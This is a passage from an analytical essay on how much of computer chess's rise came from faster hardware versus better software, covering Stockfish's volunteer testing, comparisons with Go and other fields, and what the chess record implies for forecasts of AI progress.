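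Other ideas were useless until the hardware could support them. Dailey gave the example of hash tables, which store positions the engine has already examined and need a lot of memory. He asked whether to credit the hardware or the software. A forum member, michiguel, answered "Neither!" and called it "a synergistic effect".

A reader of Christiano's figures suggested a simple formula for how the balance between hardware and software shifts. It treats an engine's rating as the logarithm of the logarithm of its computing power, plus an amount for software that rises steadily with time. If computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in proportion to time t, so hardware contributes log t, which rises at a rate of 1/t. Leaving out constants, the total rate of progress is 1/t + 1, so hardware contributes more early on and software contributes more later. The reader was guessing at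 the shape of the curve, but the guess fits the way Houdini's gains shrink. It also implies that hardware mattered most during the early part of the climb, when machines were still passing through the human range.

### A correlation over sixty years

The largest estimate of hardware's share comes from a statistical study. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and speeds of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. (The first author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Belle's Ken Thompson.) They measured computing power in positions searched per second and fitted a straight line to 31 programs:

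rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

On this line, a tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in ratings. The paper attributes the remaining 12% to all other factors, including software improvements that did not depend on computing power.

Hardware and software improved together. The year accounts for 88% of the variation in computing power, so a program running on a faster computer is nearly always a later program with better software. The regression has no separate term for time, so its estimate of hardware's effect includes most of what programmers achieved over the same decades. Neil Thompson and colleagues removed the time trend when they studied oil drilling, but not when they studied chess. They cite engineers' experiments as evidence that computing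 power causes better play. It does, but those experiments do not show that it caused 88% of the improvement. In their conclusion they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is a much broader claim.

The formula predicts a rating of about 2000 for a program that searches 6,000 positions a second. In Hippke's experiment, Stockfish 8 played at around 2850 at roughly that speed. The error of some 850 points is nearly five times the typical error for the programs in the sample, and better software is the obvious explanation.

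Positions per second is also a poor measure of hardware, because it depends on how a program is written. Laskos noticed that HIARCS searched about a third as many positions as Fritz or Crafty on the same machine. HIARCS nevertheless led the Swedish list at the end of 1997.

The study's growth rates are still useful when combined with a separate measurement of hardware's effect. Computing power grew by 38% a year, a little under half a doubling, and ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. At Grace's 30 to 60 points per doubling, hardware would have supplied 14 to 28 points of the yearly gain, or 37% to 74%. That range fits Grace's estimate of about half much better than it fits 88%.

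Yudkowsky (2013) took nearly the opposite view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wrote that in most fields where computers are visibly improving, modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer do better than ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. He called this "definitely true in computer chess", even though chess programmers put in far less work than chip makers. The comparison matters to his argument because he expects a self-improving AI to gain mostly from rewriting its code, which it can do at once, and not from new chip factories, which take years to build.

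Yudkowsky seems to be right about strong engines since about 2000. The smartphone match, Laskos's test and the comparison of Stockfish versions all favour the newer software. Hyatt's result for Crafty and Christiano's comparison with Fritz favour the newer hardware, though Christiano's covers twenty years instead of ten. The evidence for Yudkowsky's view is therefore strongest at levels of play above the human range and weakest at the levels machines passed through during the climb.

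### Could the climb have happened without faster computers?

More recent work has mostly strengthened the case for software. In *The future of computer chess* (November 2025), John Kominek tested five versions of Stockfish, each limited to a fixed number of positions per move. The largest gain from doubling that number was 100 points for Stockfish 1.31, 150 for version 5, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16. Kominek concluded that software had improved play much more than hardware speed had.

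The largest gains came at very low speeds, where nobody normally runs Stockfish, and the work an engine does on each position had changed by about a factor of two between versions. But the tests show that better software increases how much playing strength a given improvement in hardware adds. When two causes multiply each other like this, there is no single correct way to divide the result between them, just as there is no correct percentage of a rectangle's area that is due to its width.

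The same difficulty affects converting rating gains into efficiency gains. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research progress, treats a lead of D points as equivalent to multiplying computing power by e^(D/143). By this formula, one doubling is worth about 99 points, and the 130 points that Stockfish 12 gained from neural evaluation equal a factor of 2.5. But the formula assumes that a doubling is worth the same number of points at every speed. At the rates in the Houdini table, 130 points would equal a factor of about 1.3 on the slowest setting and 3.1 on the fastest one shown.

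Hippke's experiment showed that the computers of about 1994 were already fast enough to surpass the best humans, so chess after that date was not "hardware-bound" in the sense of needing faster computers to get there. That claim is much more plausible for the first decades, when machines were slower than a 386 and clever software could have done less with them. Programs also improved considerably on fixed hardware in every test, including Hyatt's, so "hardware-bound" is wrong, at least taken literally, if it means that programs would have stopped improving if chips had.

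Hippke's result suggests that if home computers had stopped improving in 1994, software alone would have covered the last part of the climb at roughly half the actual speed or faster. Software that could play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer existed by 2016 at the latest, 22 years later. With computers improving as well, home programs reached that level in 12 years.

This calculation assumes that programmers would have made the same discoveries without better computers, and they probably would not have. The Stockfish team tests its changes on a large network of machines that Kominek describes as effectively a supercomputer cluster, even though the finished engine runs on a phone. He argues that the engine would not exist in its present form if its developers had only had phones to work with. He calls the relationship between hardware and software a "causal loop" and doesn't think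 anyone can fully separate their effects. The tests with old computers measure only the computing power an engine uses while it plays, not the computing power used to find out which ideas worked. Their estimates of software's share therefore all include some progress that faster hardware made possible.

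## Is chess a typical problem for AI?

Chess was unusual in that, from the first working programs onwards, programmers had a simple method for turning extra computing speed into stronger play. Critics of the chess comparison argue that this made progress steadier, and perhaps slower, than it will be in other fields. They seem to be right that it made progress steadier, but the argument that it made progress slower is weaker, because Go lacked any such method for decades and took machines about as long as chess did.

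### How a program chooses a move

The mathematician Claude Shannon described the minimax method in 1950, in the first published article on programming a computer to play chess. A program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions with its evaluation function and works backwards, assuming each side will pick its best move.

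Suppose White has two moves and Black has two replies to each. Scores are in pawns, and positive numbers favour White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 |
| A | A2 | +3 |
| B | B1 | −2 |
| B | B2 | +9 |

Move B can win a queen, worth about nine pawns, only if Black blunders. Black will choose B1, so B is worth −2. Black's best reply to A still leaves White a pawn ahead, so White plays A. The name "minimax" comes from taking the minimum score where Black moves and the maximum where White moves.

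The number of possible positions grows very quickly with search depth. With 40 possible moves at each turn, a search of two plies ends in 1,600 positions, one of four plies in 2.6 million, and one of six plies in 4.1 billion. The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, assumes a typical game lasts 84 plies with 38 legal moves at each. A full search would have to examine about 10^133 positions, so every program has to stop early and rely on its evaluation function.

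Programs can skip many of these positions without changing their choice of move. In the example, suppose the program has worked out that A is worth +1. It then looks at B and finds that B1 scores −2. It can stop there, because B is worth at most −2 whatever B2 leads to. This trick is called alpha-beta pruning, and several researchers seem to have invented it independently in the 1950s.

The saving depends on the order in which a program examines moves. If it always happens to try the worst moves first, it saves nothing. If it always tries the best move first, with b moves at each turn and a search of n plies, the Chessprogramming wiki gives the number of final positions as

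b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding n/2 up and down. For 40 moves and six plies, this is 127,999 instead of 4.1 billion. A program can't know the best move in advance, or it wouldn't need to search, so programmers put a lot of work into guessing it.

### Why faster computers gave steady gains

The effective branching factor is the number by which a program's work grows with each extra ply. A participant in the 2008 forum debate put it at 40 for plain minimax, 6 with alpha-beta pruning, and 2 for the programs of that time. If a program can examine N positions in the time available and its effective branching factor is b, it can search to a depth of roughly

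depth = log N / log b

Each doubling of N therefore adds the same amount of depth, however fast the computer already is. To search one ply deeper, a program that examines a million positions would need to examine six million if the factor is 6, or two million if it is 2. The table assumes that computers double in speed every two years.

| Effective branching factor | Work for one more ply | Years to gain one ply | Plies gained from 1,000 times the speed |
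|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 times as much | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 6 times as much | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 | twice as much | 2 | 10 |

If each extra ply added 200 rating points, as Belle's matches suggested, and required 6 times as much computation, faster hardware alone would add 39 points a year. This probably overstates the contribution of hardware, because the actual rate was 40 to 50 points a year, better software probably supplied about half of that, and an extra ply adds less to a strong program's rating. But the calculation does explain why ratings rose linearly. Computing speed grew exponentially, so search depth grew linearly, and so did ratings for as long as each ply added about the same number of points. Later programs gained less from each ply but added plies faster, which probably helped to keep the rise linear.

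The rate of improvement depended on software even when the gains came from hardware. With plain minimax, the same assumptions give only 19 rating points a year, so the climb from a beginner's rating to Carlsen's would have taken about 110 years instead of 54.

Ensmenger writes that the performance of minimax "scaled linearly" with improvements in hardware. This is true of the number of positions a program examines, but a computer twice as fast does not search twice as deep or play twice as well.

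### The case against chess

Few problems are as convenient for AI as chess. A chess program has the exact rules, so it can work out the position after any move without playing it, millions of times a second. Every game also ends in a clear result. A program that plans a medical trial or a sales campaign has only a rough model of what will happen, and may have to wait months to learn how well its plan worked. A faster computer mostly helps such a program calculate the consequences of its faulty model more quickly.

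In fields like these, extra computing power might achieve little until somebody finds a method that can use it. Ability could stay low for decades and then rise quickly, and the chess record would be a poor guide to when the rise would start.

Ensmenger adds in his history that researchers chose steady progress over other possible gains. Shannon distinguished full search, which examines every move to a fixed depth, from selective search, which examines only the promising moves, as people do. He preferred selective search and expected full search to be slow and weak, but he explained only full search in detail. Full search turned out to be easy to program and hard to break. Peter Jennings's Microchess, written in 1976, fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Every new computer made such programs stronger at once, and tournaments and ratings let researchers demonstrate the improvement when most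 other AI research was having little success. After a full-search program, Chess 4.0, won the main American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned selective search.

John McCarthy thought computer chess had been a scientific waste. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds in two weeks and a thousand of them fit in a bottle. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a book review published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy compared computer chess to what genetics would be if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

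McCarthy listed three human abilities that chess programmers had neglected because computing power made up for them. People consider only a few moves, notice when a move that failed in one position would fail in a similar one, and divide the board into areas that they think about separately. He imagined chess on an 8-by-32 board, where he thought people would play almost as well as usual and the programs of 1997 could not search deeply. He wanted tournaments to limit computing power severely, for instance to one second a move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to compete on ideas.

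Programmers built some of the selective approach Shannon preferred into the brute-force search he expected to fail. McCarthy wrote in a footnote that he had heard Deep Blue ignored some moves deep in its search. In the 2008 forum debate, Hyatt expected most programmers to name two selective techniques as the main advances in software. One drops a line of play if a player would still be doing well after missing a turn. The other spends less effort on moves that the program has ranked as unpromising.

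McCarthy was also right that chess programs wasted a great deal of search. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989), he predicted that search could become thousands or even millions of times more efficient, and Stockfish 8 later needed only a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's search to play at Kasparov's level. But he expected radically new ideas to wipe out the competition, and programmers instead removed the waste gradually. This supports the gradualists, because well-informed people already knew the waste was there and it still wasn't removed all at once.

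### Returns to computing power in other fields

If chess were unusual in needing exponentially more computing power for steady gains, other fields should show a different pattern. Thompson and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to four other fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
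| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration, BP only | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Weather forecasting is the best of these comparisons. The average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the computing power behind the forecasts grew enormously. The improvement took so much more computing power for much the same reason as in chess, where each extra ply multiplies the work. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much calculation.

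The results for protein folding and oil are much less convincing. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could estimate the computing power for only five systems. Those five, which include both versions of AlphaFold, used very different methods. For oil, they began with four companies and dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked wrong, leaving only BP. They estimate that finding oil with a fixed amount of computing power gets harder by 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which by their estimate adds 10 points a year, so the result depends on separating two large, opposing trends.

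Software improved over the same years, which weakens all five estimates as it does the chess figure. The estimates also come from fields where people already knew that calculation would help. Forecasters and oil companies buy supercomputers because the machines can simulate the atmosphere or the movement of sound through rock, and Go has exact rules. The results are good evidence that returns diminish in such fields, but weak evidence that the same is true of most problems.

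Language models are a better test, because nobody can write down the exact rules of language or simulate a conversation perfectly. Their developers have found a similar pattern, in which each tenfold increase in training compute lowers a model's error in predicting text by a small and roughly constant percentage. But the abilities that users care about don't have to follow the same curve. If each tenfold increase in compute produced a fixed gain in ability, and compute grew by the same percentage each year, measured ability would rise in a straight line. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2026 doesn't fit this pattern. The new method behind reasoning models had apparently changed how much ability developers could get from their computers, as alpha-beta pruning did in chess.

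Diminishing returns are also weak evidence of where progress stops. Some critics of the idea of superintelligence argue that important problems become so much harder as they grow that extra intelligence would achieve little. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern's website, replies that chess and Go are hard in this way, yet machines beat people at both. A program can win at chess without solving it, as long as it makes fewer mistakes than its opponent. The essay also cites the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, which is famously intractable. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

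### How long machines took elsewhere

For several other tasks, AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to get from beginner level to the level of the best humans. The last column gives the time from the first attempt instead, using dates from the same AI Impacts pages.

| Task | Beginner level to top human level | Years | Years from first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 to 2006 | 49 | 49 |
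| Draughts | about 1956 to 1994 | about 38 | 43 |
| Go | before 1987 to 2017 | over 30 | 49 |
| StarCraft | 1998 to 2018 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Recognising images | 2012 to 2015 | 3 | over 17 |

Most of these figures are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which had no ratings because they did not play in human tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its data as somewhat unreliable. It dates the end of the crossing to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. Neglect may also have lengthened the crossing in draughts. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people wrongly concluded from an early program's win in 1962 that the game was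 solved, and researchers largely ignored it for over 25 years.

The StarCraft figure combines two games. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) starts with the original game of 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs thought a program could have beaten a novice from the beginning. It ends with DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat a strong professional at StarCraft II in 2018. That player had finished about 13th in the year's championship series, so this is not quite the top of the human range. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) reports that a later version could defeat 99.8% of players.

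People who expect a fast takeoff would most like to use the image figure, but it rests on very few people. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the test allows five guesses at what each one contains. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set beginner level by testing five people, whose median score was 81%. The top human level is the score of a single trained annotator, who got 5.1% of images wrong. The best programs' error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Talented people who practised for years might have done much better than the annotator, in which case programs would have taken longer to cross the human range.

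Counting the years from the first attempt makes the tasks look much more alike. Image recognition programs took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, while chess programs apparently started there, partly because minimax worked so early. Whether the years below human level should count depends on the question. They give researchers time to prepare, but the public may not notice a machine that is worse than a child.

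The more recent crossings are shorter, which could mean that AI now passes through human ability faster. It could also be an effect of when AI Impacts made the list. A crossing that began in 2012 could appear as complete in 2020 only if it took eight years or less, so slower ones that began then would be missing. The long chess record has the opposite selection bias, and five tasks are too few to correct for either bias.

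Newer tests often don't show how long AI took to cross the range of human ability. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers sometimes compare machines only with experts, so nobody records when a machine passed a beginner. The International Mathematical Olympiad has this problem, because even its weakest contestants are far better at mathematics than most people. Google DeepMind's systems went quickly from silver-medal standard in 2024 to gold in 2025, but that final step leaves out most of the human range.

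### Comparing chess with Go

Go is the most useful comparison for judging how much the structure of chess explains the computer chess record. Like chess, Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear result, but it did not start with a method for turning computing speed into playing strength.

Go has 361 possible opening moves, and the average over a game is about 250. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning only reduces the effective branching factor to about 16, so searching one ply deeper takes four doublings of speed, compared with about two and a half in chess. An evaluation function is also much harder to write for Go. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) estimated that the best Go program was twenty levels behind the human champion, when the best chess program was only about three levels behind Kasparov. McCarthy expected Go to need a totally different kind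 of research. Go programs improved greatly after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing out many possible continuations, and again when AlphaGo combined this with neural networks.

Go programs took 49 years from the first attempt to reach the level of the best human players, the same as chess programs. This makes it hard to argue that progress in chess was slow because the game suited brute force. That suitability more likely sped up progress, since chess programs passed the best humans about a decade before Go programs did.

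Chess and Go differ more clearly in how steady progress was. Computing power explains much less of the variation in ratings in Go than in chess, and Go programs typically fall about 400 points from the fitted line, compared with 180 in chess. Some of that scatter probably comes from bad data, because Thompson and colleagues had to infer many Go ratings from opponents' ranks and handicaps. But one would also expect more scatter in Go if its programmers had to wait for new ideas while chess programmers could always rely on faster computers.

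The structure of chess therefore seems to explain a good part of why computer chess progressed smoothly, but little of why that progress took as long as it did. This makes chess a better model for today's AI than for most twentieth-century AI research, because developers of language models also have a method for turning computing power into better performance. As long as that method keeps working, fairly smooth progress is a reasonable guess.

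Chess programs gain 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so crossing the human range takes between eight and nine such increases. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, and at that rate the crossing takes about 60 years. At the 95% annual growth seen in Go, it would take about 30 years.

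## Did a small and stable research effort make progress look gradual?

Chess programs improved partly because people worked on them, but nobody recorded that work as carefully as computing speed. If the number of people stayed much the same, the steady rise in ratings shows what constant effort yields and is little guide to a field whose effort multiplies. If the number grew steeply while ratings rose in a straight line, that is evidence that each person-year of work achieved less than before.

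The available counts are patchy, but they suggest that research effort was small and fairly steady in the 1980s and 1990s, then increased greatly after 2013 without making the top ratings rise noticeably faster.

### The same curve from different amounts of work

Suppose ratings rise 50 points a year for forty years and, for simplicity, that the whole gain comes from programmers' work. If 100 people work on chess throughout, each person adds half a point a year. If the number of people instead doubles every five years, there are 256 times as many at the end, and each person adds 1/256 as much per year as at the start. The graph of ratings is the same in both cases, but the two cases imply very different things about what would happen if a field hired ten times as many people.

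In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring chess programs' improvement against computing resources and the total time engineers had spent on the algorithms, rather than against calendar time. He objected to forecasts that extend a trend at the same yearly rate even after the engineers behind it have changed. On this view, the gain of 50 points a year depended on the particular programmers who worked on chess.

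Even a long record is not enough to fit such a model unless it includes periods in which effort changed sharply and ratings had time to respond. *Estimating Idea Production* tried something similar for the American economy, with 67 years of data on productivity and the number of researchers. Both series rose so steadily together that the 67 observations were worth about three for estimating how extra researchers affect the pace of progress. The chess record has the same weakness wherever effort was flat or rose smoothly.

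### How many people worked on chess?

The leading programs had very few authors. David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote Chess 4.0, Ken Thompson built Belle with Joe Condon, and three people wrote the main technical account of Deep Blue. Many of the commercial engines that followed were written largely by one programmer, such as Frans Morsch's Fritz and Robert Houdart's Houdini. ICGA's *World Computer Chess Championship* (2024), a set of posters from the event's organizer, lists nine entries at the fiftieth-anniversary championship, eight of them with a single author.

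Author counts are a crude measure of effort. Grace points out that even for a one-person chess project, outsiders don't know how much time the person spends on it or how many of the ideas came from others. IBM paid the Deep Blue team to work on chess for years, while many of their rivals were hobbyists.

Championship entries give a rough idea of how many serious projects existed. Game AI Forum's *World Computer Chess Championship* lists 13 participants at the first event in 1974 and 22 in 1983. The next four championships had 22, 24, 22 and 24. The field peaked at 30 in 1999.

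There was only one complete chess program in 1957, so the number of projects must have multiplied before 1974. Effort was not stable over the whole climb, then, but the ratings from those years are too uncertain to show how this affected the programs' strength. From 1983 to 1995 the number of entrants barely changed, while the best rating on the Swedish list rose by about 60 points a year. This period is the best-recorded part of the climb through the human range, but the objection about constant effort is also strongest here.

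Grace assumed in 2013 that the number of people working on a problem, and the outside help they get, usually stay roughly stable over a few years. The championship figures support that for the 1980s and early 1990s. Grace used the assumption only to interpret jumps in progress, reasoning that something other than a change in effort probably caused those that occurred over a short span. The assumption doesn't justify treating effort as constant over forty years.

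Computer chess had a couple of dozen small teams, so Yudkowsky was surely right that chess programmers put in far less work than chip makers. But the objection depends on how fast the effort grew, and a small effort can grow quickly.

His comparison also gives a reason to doubt that the research effort was constant. His paper describes Intel's research as growing exponentially, in both hours and money. Chess programmers benefited from that research whenever they bought a new computer, and faster hardware probably accounted for about half of the rise in ratings. So even when the number of chess programmers was flat, Intel's fast-growing research helped ratings rise at a steady rate.

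After 1999 the championship stops being a useful guide to how many programmers were working on chess. It had nine participants in 2015 and three in 2016, yet the top Swedish rating rose by 45 points a year between 1999 and 2016. Programmers were still working on chess, but many had stopped entering this tournament. Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* suggests that strong free engines helped to drive them away by reducing the commercial rewards and raising suspicions of copying.

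### From three programmers to thousands of volunteers

Stockfish, which began in 2008, is an open-source chess engine, so anybody may read, copy and change its code. In 2010 it was the work of three programmers and ranked second in the world, 60 to 70 points behind the best version of the commercial engine Rybka 3 (Romstad, Kiiski and colleagues, 2010, *Interview with Tord Romstad (Norway) Joona Kiiski (Finland) Marco Costalba (Italy)*).

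In early 2013 Gary Linscott added Fishtest, a system that lets volunteers lend their computers to the project. When a developer submits a change to the code, Fishtest has the volunteers' machines play the new version against the old one until the results are clear enough to accept or reject the change.

Testing a change takes many games because most changes are tiny. If half the games are drawn, the standard deviation of a single game's result is about 0.35 points. A 20-Elo improvement raises the expected score from 50% to 52.9%, and after about 600 games that gain is twice the standard error. A two-Elo improvement raises the expected score only to 50.3%, so detecting it with the same confidence takes about 60,000 games, a hundred times as many.

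Soon after the launch, Linscott reported in the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that up to six computers at a time had played over 400,000 games, enough to check about seven two-point improvements. The project then grew very quickly.

| Date | Developers | Volunteer testers | Total processor time | Total games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 | – | up to 6 computers | – | 400,000 |
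| May 2014 | 52 | 744 | – | – |
| April 2015 | – | – | 250 years | 165 million |
| June 2018 | 162 | 1,130 | – | – |
| July 2024 | 363 | 2,226 | – | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | 20,200 years | 10 billion |
| November 2026 | – | – | 20,900 years | 10.3 billion |

The figures for 2018 and 2024 come from the Chessprogramming wiki, and those for June 2026 from Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*. Fishtest played about 75 million games a year in its first two years or so. Over the next eleven it averaged nearly 900 million a year, enough to check some 15,000 two-point improvements annually. Growth has since stopped or nearly stopped. Between June and November 2026, volunteers contributed processor time at a rate of about 1,700 years per year, slightly below the average since 2015. Continued growth would have put the rate well above that average.

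The number of people is harder to estimate. The wiki lists 196 code authors up to version 15.1 in 2022, not counting the founders and the inventors of Stockfish's neural evaluation, but the project's list of roles includes only three active maintainers of the engine (there is a separate list for Fishtest). Most contributors probably work on it for a few hours now and then. Outsiders also did a good deal of the work. The developers borrowed their type of neural network from shogi, and they trained the network for Stockfish 18 on over 100 billion positions evaluated by the rival engine Leela Chess Zero.

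### Did sharing and extra testing speed things up?

Programmers who benefited from open source were sure it helped. In an interview Grace quotes, Houdart says that twenty years earlier he would have had to invent every part of an engine himself, but that now you are "no longer obliged to sit in your corner reinventing the wheel." He wrote Houdini alone, but took many search and evaluation techniques from the open-source engine IPPOLIT, and Stockfish inspired its use of several processors. Linscott, in *Personal Projects*, calls open source "a huge advantage" for testing, because commercial programmers usually had only their own small cluster of computers.

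Grace looked for this effect in the ratings up to 2013 and did not find it. The biggest jump came in 2008 from Rybka 3, a commercial engine with secret code. Progress then stalled, so there were no later gains to credit to open source.

Sharing could easily improve the field without raising the top ratings, though, because published ideas may mostly help weaker programmers catch up. Grace's search also could not have found the effect of large-scale testing, because she was writing in the year Fishtest started.

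Later ratings allow a better test, because the Swedish testers kept the same computer for several years at a time. Any gain by the leading engine during those years had to come from software.

| Period | Leading engines | Gain in points | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2007 | all commercial | 226 | 38 |
| 2007 to 2013 | all commercial | 186 | 31 |
| 2013 to 2016 | Komodo and Stockfish | 125 | 42 |
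| 2017 to 2021 | Komodo and Stockfish | 172 | 43 |

The figure for 2007 to 2013 excludes 120 points for the new computer of 2008. The rate after 2013 is slightly higher than before, but a difference of five or ten points a year is within the uncertainty of these lists. Testing surged when Fishtest arrived, without a comparable surge in the rate of improvement.

Stockfish improved quickly at first. According to Wikipedia, it gained 120 points in the twelve months after Fishtest began and reached the top of the major rating lists. Part of that gain was catching up, because it started some way behind the leaders. Komodo, a commercial engine with a handful of developers, kept pace for several years with Stockfish, which had hundreds of volunteers. Komodo beat Stockfish in the TCEC finals of 2014 and 2015, and still led the Swedish list at the end of 2016 and 2017.

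Komodo's developers could read Stockfish's code, so they were not working in isolation. But Stockfish's advantage as the larger project was slow to appear. Stockfish won the 2022 TCEC final between the two engines by 59.5 to 40.5, a lead of about 67 rating points, or roughly a year and a half of progress.

The extra work may have been largely wasted, or improvements may have become so much harder to find that keeping up the old pace took more and more work. The number of test games needed to gain a rating point favours the second explanation. In Fishtest's first year, Stockfish gained a point for about every 600,000 test games, if that year had an average share of the early test games. Since mid-2021 it has gained about 31 points a year in short games on the Computer Chess Index, and each point has taken more than 20 million test games. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, but the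 number of test games per point has probably risen at least thirtyfold.

Some of that increase must come from programs nearing perfect play, where even a very good idea adds few points. We can't assume that returns fell as steeply when programs were still weaker than people.

The answer also depends on how one measures output. *Estimating Idea Production* measures it by how much less computing power Stockfish needs to play equally well. By this measure, the engine improved by 55% a year, while the number of tests completed each day grew by 23% a year. Output therefore grew faster than effort, even though each rating point took more and more effort to gain. The 55% is approximate because it depends on the paper's fixed conversion from rating points to computing power.

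Because the number of tests rose and fell from month to month, the paper could also check whether more testing led to faster progress. It found a link that would arise by chance only about once in 250 times if testing had no effect. But taking effort into account improved the model's predictions only slightly, and the paper warns that cause and effect might run the other way, with people putting in more work when progress looks promising. That does happen in chess. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that the strength of Leela Chess Zero gave Stockfish's developers a "motivation boost". (What these data imply about r, the returns to research effort, is a separate question about AI that improves itself.)

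Christiano assumed that effort had grown steeply. When he compared Fritz with Stockfish 8, he remarked that investment had grown much faster in software than in hardware, but he gave no figures. He is plausibly right about the leading project, since Morsch wrote Fritz's engine largely alone and Stockfish had 52 developers by 2014. It is less clear whether he is right about the whole field, because some of those developers might otherwise have been writing rival engines. If he is, a rapidly growing workforce produced the fiftyfold saving in computing power that he found, and a constant one would have achieved less.

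### What happens when effort multiplies?

AI companies are now adding staff and money very quickly, so we can't infer directly from chess how long AI progress will take or how smooth it will be. Grace argued in 2013 that AI close to human level will be extremely valuable and should attract far more investment than earlier software did, so past rates of improvement are not necessarily a good guide.

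Suppose another field has to make progress like that of chess over its forty years, and its research effort doubles every year. How much this growth shortens the time needed depends on what research effort was like in chess and how well the field can use extra people.

| Assumption about chess | Length of the new climb |
|---|---|
| Effort was constant, and twice the staff work twice as fast | about 5 years |
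| Effort was constant, but it takes four times the staff to work twice as fast | about 8 years |
| Effort grew by 23% a year, and each doubling added the same number of points | about 12 years |

The shortest estimate adds up the work done over five years of doubling, which comes to about 45 years of work at the starting level. It probably overstates what large teams can do, since, as Yudkowsky notes in his paper, a hundred people usually can't do in one year what ten people can do in ten. The longest estimate is only an illustration, because its 23% figure comes from Fishtest, which dates from long after machines had passed humans. All three estimates ignore hardware gains, which chess programmers could not have sped up by hiring more people.

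Even the longest estimate is less than a third of forty years. People who quote the chess figure as a forecast assume, usually without saying so, that AI research will grow no faster than chess programming did. But the same reasoning should make people cautious about extending today's AI trends. If rapid progress depends on effort that doubles every year or two, progress will slow when companies can no longer find the money or the people to keep that up, even if research gets no harder.

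This objection does less to explain the smoothness of the chess record than its length. In a field with twenty small teams, one programmer's good idea can raise the top rating a lot. Christiano argues that a field with thousands of researchers should depend less on any single person. So if small, stable effort distorted the chess curve, it probably made it bumpier than a larger field's would have been, though steady hardware gains helped smooth it.

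Faster progress also makes jumps look smaller when people measure them in years. Rybka's gain of 183 points in 2008 equaled more than three years of progress in chess. In a field advancing ten times as fast, the same gain would equal about four months of progress. By AI Impacts' measure, that field would look smoother than chess, although people would have a tenth of the time to react to each advance.

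A sudden change in effort is more likely to break a trend. Fishtest grew from six computers to hundreds of volunteers in little over a year, but Stockfish was then competing with engines built on decades of ideas. A company that put the same resources into a problem few people had worked on could get much further ahead before anyone else noticed.

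## Does the width of the human range in chess count against a narrow human range of intelligence?

Machines took about half a century to cross the human range in chess. This is good evidence that AI can be slow to cross the human range in a skill even though human brains are nearly alike. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because much of the gap in skill between a beginner and a champion comes from practice.

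### The argument from similar brains

Yudkowsky argued for a narrow human range in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay built around two drawings. The first shows intelligence as people usually picture it, as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In the second, which shows Yudkowsky's own view, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left-hand end of a line that continues far to the right. He calls the distance between the village idiot and Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though Einstein perhaps has some minor genetic differences, and a chimpanzee could not tell the two apart.

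The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was astonished, because he thought that end of the line was for a computer the size of a planet. They may have been measuring different things, since Einstein's achievements were far from ordinary even though his brain was built much like anyone else's.

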